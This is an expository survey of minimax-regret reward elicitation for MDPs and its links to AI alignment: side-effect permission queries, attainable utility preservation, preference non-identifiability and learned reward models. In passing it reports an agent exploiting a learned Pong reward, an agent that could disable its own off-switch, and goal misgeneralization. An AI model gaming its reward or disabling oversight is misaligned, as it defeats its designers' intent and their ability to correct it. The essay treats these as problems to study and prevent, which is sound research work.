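The hand-washing reward is the sum of four terms, for task completion, progress, delay and prompting. To answer a bound query about one state-action pair, the caregiver must therefore weigh all four at once. Separate questions about each term would be easier.

In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier develop ways of choosing questions for rewards of this kind, along with exact and approximate algorithms for finding robust policies. They evaluate these on server allocation and assistive technology. The states in these problems consist of several attributes x₁, …, xₙ, and the reward is additive:

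r(x) = r₁(x₁) + r₂(x₂) + … + rₙ(xₙ).

Decision analysts already had a standard way to elicit such functions for one-off choices. Boutilier's (2009) slides give the example of a car whose utility is a weighted sum of scores for colour (weight 0.3), doors (0.2) and power (0.5). "Local" questions establish the scores within one attribute, such as how good metallic blue is on a scale where grey is 0 and cherry red is 1. "Global" questions then fix the weights, and an additive model with n attributes needs 2n global questions. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2007) extended regret-based questioning to models whose terms can each depend on a small group of attributes.

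In the hand-washing problem, a local question could ask whether the caregiver would rather have one gentle prompt for certain or a gamble between no prompt and a call for help, with everything else held equal. A global question would compare the importance of prompting with that of delay. Local answers also fit the regret machinery, even when the weights are unknown. If the user says that x's score is at least b on a scale from the worst setting of attribute i to the best, then

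rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(worst) ≥ b · (rᵢ(best) − rᵢ(worst)),

which is a linear constraint on the rewards.

Additive rewards also make it easier to ask about whole policies. Summing a policy's occupancy frequencies over all the other attributes gives how often each setting of one attribute occurs, such as each type of prompt. Regan's slides propose showing the user two sets of these frequencies and asking which is better. For example, the caregiver could choose between frequent gentle prompts with rare calls for help and fewer prompts with more calls. The answer again gives a linear constraint, but only on the prompting term.

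The user's preferences may not be additive. A long delay might bother someone much more after an intrusive prompt than before one, and a sum of separate terms for delay and prompting can't represent that. One remedy Regan suggests is to add a bonus for a particular combination of features and compute minimax regret over the possible combinations as well as the possible rewards.

### Simulated answers and human ones

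In the experiments described above, a program answered the questions by looking up a known true reward function, so it never made a mistake. The starting ranges in the 2011 tests were also built to contain the true rewards, whereas a real expert might give a range that is too narrow.

The method treats every answer as a hard constraint. Suppose B's true reward is 0.35, but the user mistakenly says that it is at least 0.65. The method then computes that always playing B is optimal and has a max regret of zero, although that policy earns 0.5 less than always playing A. Later questions can't correct the mistake, because the true reward function is no longer in R. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of 60 correct answers in a row would be only about 30%.

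Small mistakes in the user's answers have a limited effect on regret. If every true reward is within δ of the corresponding reward in some function still in R, the user's actual regret exceeds the reported max regret by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). Occupancy frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ), so an error of δ changes the value of each of the two policies in the comparison by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 puts actual regret at most 0.2 above the reported max regret. People are most likely to answer wrongly when the true reward is close to b, where a wrong answer does the least harm.

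Standard gambles may introduce larger and more systematic errors. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, a University of Waterloo thesis, shows that the usual elicitation process, which assumes people maximise expected utility, can be incompatible with cumulative prospect theory, a model that describes risky choices better. Under that theory, people tend to underweight large probabilities. If a user treats the 82.5% chance in the earlier lottery as if it were 65%, the lottery seems worth only 0.3. The user would then prefer getting B for certain even if its reward were 0.35, which is the wrong answer described above.

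Regan and Boutilier proposed letting users answer "not sure", since they might not always have a definite answer. The slides interpret this answer as meaning that the reward is within some margin δ of b. Then "not sure" can be more informative than a yes or no. If the user is unsure whether B's reward is at least 0.65 and δ is 0.05, B's reward is between 0.6 and 0.7, so B is optimal. But people can also be unsure because they have never experienced the outcome or don't understand the question, and in that case the constraint could exclude the true reward.

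Even with better wording, users may confuse immediate reward with long-term value when they answer a bound query. Regan and Boutilier therefore also suggested asking users which of two trajectories, or sequences of states and actions, they prefer, so that they can see the consequences. Trajectories contain a lot of irrelevant detail, so Regan and Boutilier proposed summarising them by counting the events that carry a reward, as in "three gentle prompts and one long delay". Watching an expert requires no questions, but human behaviour doesn't always translate easily into the states and actions of the planner's model.

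Weng and Zanuttini, in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (2013), avoid numerical questions. They assume that the user can rank the individual rewards from worst to best but can't put numbers on them. Their algorithm runs value iteration on the MDP, but keeps track of which rewards each action leads to instead of adding them up. When it can't tell from the ranking and earlier answers which of two actions is better, it asks a human tutor to compare two sequences of rewards. Each comparison gives a linear constraint, so the possible reward functions again form a polytope. Comparing long sequences may be hard for the tutor too.

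There is some evidence from real users, but it concerns one-off choices. In *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) had 40 people use a system that helps students find rental housing. It asked about their preferences while recommending apartments by minimax regret. They found that the criterion was effective and that users could understand it. Simple but ambiguous questions worked as well as more demanding ones with a precise meaning in utility theory, which is encouraging for replacing standard gambles with something easier. But a student can picture an apartment and judge it as a whole, while a caregiver answering a bound query has to value a single prompt separately from whether it gets the person's hands washed.

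## What does the work offer to reward specification and value learning in AI alignment?

Regan and Boutilier wanted to spare users effort. Their papers do not discuss AI safety, but later authors connected the work to it. AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, starts from the same problem: a system needs a reward function, and people struggle to write down one that captures everything they care about. Writing down this function is called reward specification. In value learning, the system instead infers what people want from their answers, corrections or behaviour.

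A system that optimises a slightly wrong reward function can do a lot of damage, because it has no incentive to protect anything the function leaves out. Regan and Boutilier treat the available reward information as incomplete evidence, bound the harm that the missing part can do, and identify which missing facts could change the decision.

### Asking permission for side effects

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh applied these ideas to side effects, the changes a system makes to its surroundings while pursuing its goal. For example, a housekeeping robot that leaves doors open may let the cat out, which its owner may not have thought to warn it about. The paper addresses how to choose what such a robot should ask permission for.

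In their main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. The other routes go through a closed door, and the quicker ones also involve moving a box that may hold something fragile. The user knows which of these changes are acceptable, but the robot doesn't.

The robot sorts the features of its environment into free, locked and unknown, and treats every unknown feature as locked until the user permits a change. It then finds the best policy under that restriction by solving a linear program over occupancy frequencies, with the frequency set to zero for every state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed.

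To decide what to ask, the robot first computes the best policy for different combinations of permissions, much as Regan and Boutilier list nondominated policies. A feature is relevant only if one of these policies changes it. In the example, a third box and a third door are irrelevant because no optimal policy changes them, whatever the user allows. That leaves four relevant features and 16 combinations, 11 of which the algorithm can skip.

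The robot may ask one question about at most k features. To choose it, Zhang and colleagues adapt Regan and Boutilier's pairwise max regret, which compares two policies, so that it compares two questions. A question's regret is the value the robot loses by asking it instead of the best other question of the same size. Its max regret is the largest such loss over everything the user might allow.

Suppose the carpet route is worth 10, moving a box and opening the door is worth 9, opening the door and walking around the boxes is worth 7, and a long detour that changes nothing is worth 4. If the robot can ask about two features, the possible questions compare as follows.

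| Features in the question | Worst case: the user would allow | Value after this question | Value after the best question | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Door and box | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Carpet and box | Door and box | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Door and box | Carpet only | 4 | 10 | 6 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door. Permission to move the box is useless without permission to open the door.

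Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty, while other cells carried a random penalty between 0 and 1, so permission to cross carpets could reduce the robot's total penalty. One route along the edge never had carpets, so it was always safe. Over 1,500 trials, the algorithm matched exhaustive search in finding the question with the lowest max regret, but its running time grew much less with k.

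Zhang and colleagues mainly compared their method with a greedy heuristic adapted from Viappiani and Boutilier's work on recommender systems. The greedy questions were often as good when k, the number of carpets the robot could ask about, was small. Their method's advantage was largest when k was 4 and all ten carpets were relevant. When k was close to 10, even random questions did well. Zhang and colleagues also measured expected regret, assuming a fixed probability that the user permits each change. Their method still beat the greedy one unless that probability was close to 0 or 1.

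Zhang and colleagues' robot uses regret only to choose which question to ask. It chooses its actions by a far more cautious rule, and never crosses the carpet without permission, however small the possible harm and however long the detour. A planner that followed Regan and Boutilier would cross without permission if doing so lowered its max regret. Because Zhang and colleagues separate the two choices, a rough approximation in the search for a question can make the question less useful without making the robot unsafe.

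### Where does the feasible reward set come from?

The safety rule protects only what the designers thought to represent, so if the model has no feature for the cat, the robot won't ask about it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, object to both approaches because designers may be unable to specify all the relevant constraints or a reasonable feasible set of reward functions.

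Widening the feasible set until it must contain the true reward function makes the regret bound nearly useless. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues for the case where every reward can be anything between −1 and 1. In that case, every policy's max regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

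To prove this, let D be that largest regret, occurring under a reward function r whose best policy is g and worst is h, so that r · g − r · h = D. The planner's policy f has regret of at least r · g − r · f under r. The reward function −r is also feasible, and under it f has regret of at least r · f − r · h, because h is now the best policy. The two regrets add up to at least D, so one of them is at least D/2.

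In the A/B/C example, allowing all three rewards to lie anywhere between −1 and 1 raises minimax regret from 6/7 to about 13.3, when the largest possible regret is 20. Asking the user questions can narrow these ranges again, but answering them takes work. Wider ranges don't help if the true reward depends on something missing from the state description.

Turner and colleagues propose doing without a feasible set. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises actions that change how well the system could pursue other goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for auxiliary function i. The penalty for a is

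Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|,

which the method rescales, multiplies by a weight λ and subtracts from the ordinary reward. Breaking a vase changes the value of every goal that involves the vase, so it incurs a penalty even if nobody mentioned vases.

In small grid worlds, as few as five random auxiliary functions prevented side effects such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. The version that learned without a model of its environment failed one test, in which the agent could disable its own off-switch. The method also gives no bound on the user's loss and doesn't learn what the user wants. It is better seen as a complement to questioning the user, since it aims to keep the situation correctable until the right reward function is known.

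### What behaviour can and can't reveal

Regan and Boutilier suggested that watching an expert could also shrink the feasible set, assuming the expert's policy is at least as good as the alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann examine what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner". The planner is the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, including all its biases, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

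Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. An expert who always plays A in the A/B/C example may believe that A is best, or may play A out of habit whatever the rewards are. If it is habit, B's reward could still be anywhere between 0.3 and 1.0. More observation doesn't help, because this is true even if the observer can already predict the expert perfectly.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person cares about nothing and just follows a fixed policy. Another combines the negative of the person's reward function with a planner that minimises reward instead of maximising it. This predicts exactly the same behaviour as the sensible explanation and is about as simple. To rule out such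 explanations, an observer needs assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to their values, which observation alone can't supply.

Learning from a user's answers also requires an assumption about the user's behaviour. The answer "B is worth at least 0.65 to me" is direct evidence about B, but it narrows the feasible set only if the system assumes that the user understands the question and answers truthfully. This assumption is more modest than the one behind watching an expert, because the user has to get only one comparison right, whereas the expert has to plan well over a long sequence of actions.

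### Advance limits and changing options

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) raises two further objections. They concern a 2004 regret-based method for auctions but are also relevant to MDPs. The first is that minimax regret bounds the loss once the user has answered questions, but does not limit in advance how many questions will be needed. The second is that a regret bound for one set of options may not hold for another.

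Regan and Boutilier's simpler rule, which always halves the largest gap between a reward's upper and lower bounds, partly answers the first objection. When each unknown reward has its own range, the number of questions needed can be limited in advance. If no gap is wider than Δ, the policy that is optimal for the midpoints has a max regret of at most Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and starting gaps of 1, seven questions per reward bring max regret below 0.08. But this limit relies on learning every reward fairly precisely. The savings from skipping irrelevant rewards depend on the problem and are not guaranteed.

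The second objection holds in the A/B/C example. Once the user says that B's reward is at least 0.65, always playing B has a max regret of zero. If a new action D with a known reward of 0.8 becomes available, minimax regret goes back up to 6/7. The user's answers remain valid, though, so the system can start from the smaller feasible set and ask only about what the new option has made relevant.

Zilberstein and colleagues wanted results that carry over to new options, so they tried to learn the user's whole utility function. They applied their method to the rules for allocating donor hearts in the United States. Participants compared the overall results of two hypothetical allocation systems on six measures, including life years gained, survival on the waiting list and distance travelled, whereas earlier studies had often asked people which of two patients should get an organ. Regan had proposed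 a similar comparison for MDP policies.

The 26 participants, from academic communities, each answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Each participant's utility function was a weighted sum of the six measures. Life years gained had the largest average weight, 0.37, and distance the smallest, 0.04. The researchers then trained an allocation policy on the averaged weights using data from early 2019 and simulated it on the rest of that year. It achieved 0.95 of the utility of an ideal policy given information about the future, compared with 0.66 for the current US policy.

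Most of that improvement did not depend on the questions, since a simple rule that always picks the patient predicted to gain the most life years scored 0.92. The study is more informative about whether people can answer such questions. On ten extra comparisons, the fitted utility function matched participants' exact answers 75.8% of the time, or 80.0% when they expressed a clear preference. Some mismatches may come from the limits of the weighted sum rather than from participants' mistakes, but treating every answer as a hard constraint would be risky with data like these.

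In simulations, Zilberstein and colleagues' method also needed fewer questions than a minimax-regret method to learn six weights to a given accuracy. This test favours their method, because the main advantage of minimax regret is that it can stop asking questions before the weights are accurate.

### Comparison with learned reward models

Developers of language models usually learn rewards from human comparisons in a different way. People see two responses and pick the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to assign each response x a score r(x) so that the probability of preferring x to y is

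1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

If two responses' scores differ by 2, for instance, people would be expected to prefer the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time. The developers then use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to make the language model produce high-scoring responses.

Learning scores from human comparisons is much more robust to human error than Regan and Boutilier's method. A mistaken comparison shifts the scores a little, but in their method it can permanently rule out the true reward function. Learned scores also work for free text, where nobody could list the states or work out which policies are nondominated.

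It gives up the bound. The usual procedure produces a single reward function, and training pushes the system towards whatever that function overrates. Turner and colleagues mention an agent that exploited a learned reward predictor in the video game Pong by volleying the ball indefinitely. A feasible reward set would at least record which rewards remain uncertain, though this wouldn't always make the system cautious, as the preference for B over A shows.

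The two approaches might be combined when the reward function has a compact structure. A recent paper by Boutilier and colleagues on image generation represents each user's reward function as a weighted sum of a few typical users' reward functions. The method learns the weights from pairwise comparisons, and its personalised images beat the original model's in 66.2% of comparisons. Having only a few unknown weights keeps the reward dimension low, which makes minimax regret practical, but the paper's abstract describes an ordinary statistical fit and no regret bound.

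### Choosing a policy and training one

Regan and Boutilier's planner computes its policy explicitly and then carries it out, so a regret guarantee for the policy also covers the system's behaviour. This doesn't necessarily hold for a neural network, which may do well in training by pursuing a different goal that happens to earn the same reward there (goal misgeneralization).

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use minimax regret to reduce goal misgeneralization. They take the criterion from Savage and do not cite Regan and Boutilier, so their work is a parallel application. In their setting the reward function is known, and the adversary chooses the training environment rather than the reward function.

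In one of their tests, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and in most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of the mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1% of the attainable reward, so ordinary training may leave this behavior in place. An adversary that looks for high regret will pick the mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

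Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of optimal for every mix of the available environments. The minimum is zero in their main setting, because the policy can observe which environment it is in and so can be optimal in all of them. Regan and Boutilier's planner can't observe the user's reward function, so its minimax regret is usually above zero.

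In practice, the results were weaker than the theorem. In the corner maze, ordinary training failed until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere, while all the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1% did. But in a harder task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. It estimated regret by treating the agent's best result so far in a level as the maximum, and that figure was too low where good results were rare. When given the true maximum, the same method succeeded at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

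The theorem also requires a reliable reward signal in the unusual environments, where a designer is most likely to have overlooked something. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as underspecified in those environments, which would be the problem Regan and Boutilier originally studied.

### Users who don't yet know what they want

Boutilier has continued to work on elicitation, now with language models. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues start with complete profiles of people's film tastes. They delete one piece of information at a time, and a language model writes a question to recover each piece. They then train a smaller model to ask these questions in reverse order, from general questions about genre to specific ones about directors or humour.

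With a simulated user answering, training raised the similarity between the recovered and true profiles from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, a standard measure of text overlap. Montazeralghaem and colleagues use no regret criterion and try to recover the whole profile, whereas Regan and Boutilier in 2009 tried to leave as much of the reward function unknown as they safely could.

Both approaches assume that the preferences already exist. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that people often form them during the conversation. A first-time buyer of hiking boots can't say how deep the treads should be without knowing what tread depth does. In their study, 25 people answered questions about ten features of a sweater, and all of them needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and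 in 75% after an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues also built a shopping benchmark with simulated users who learn about features only when the system asks, shows or explains in the right way. None of the five language models they tested, all since superseded, got above 56% accuracy in any product category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full preferences from the start, but only 27.6% after five turns of conversation. The models asked many questions but rarely explained anything. Saracay and colleagues relate this to scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do.

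A caregiver who has never seen how someone reacts to an intrusive prompt may have no settled value for Regan and Boutilier's method to find, which is a more fundamental problem than noisy answers. An explanation may help the caregiver answer, but it may also change an earlier judgement, and the method has no way to expand the feasible set again when that happens.
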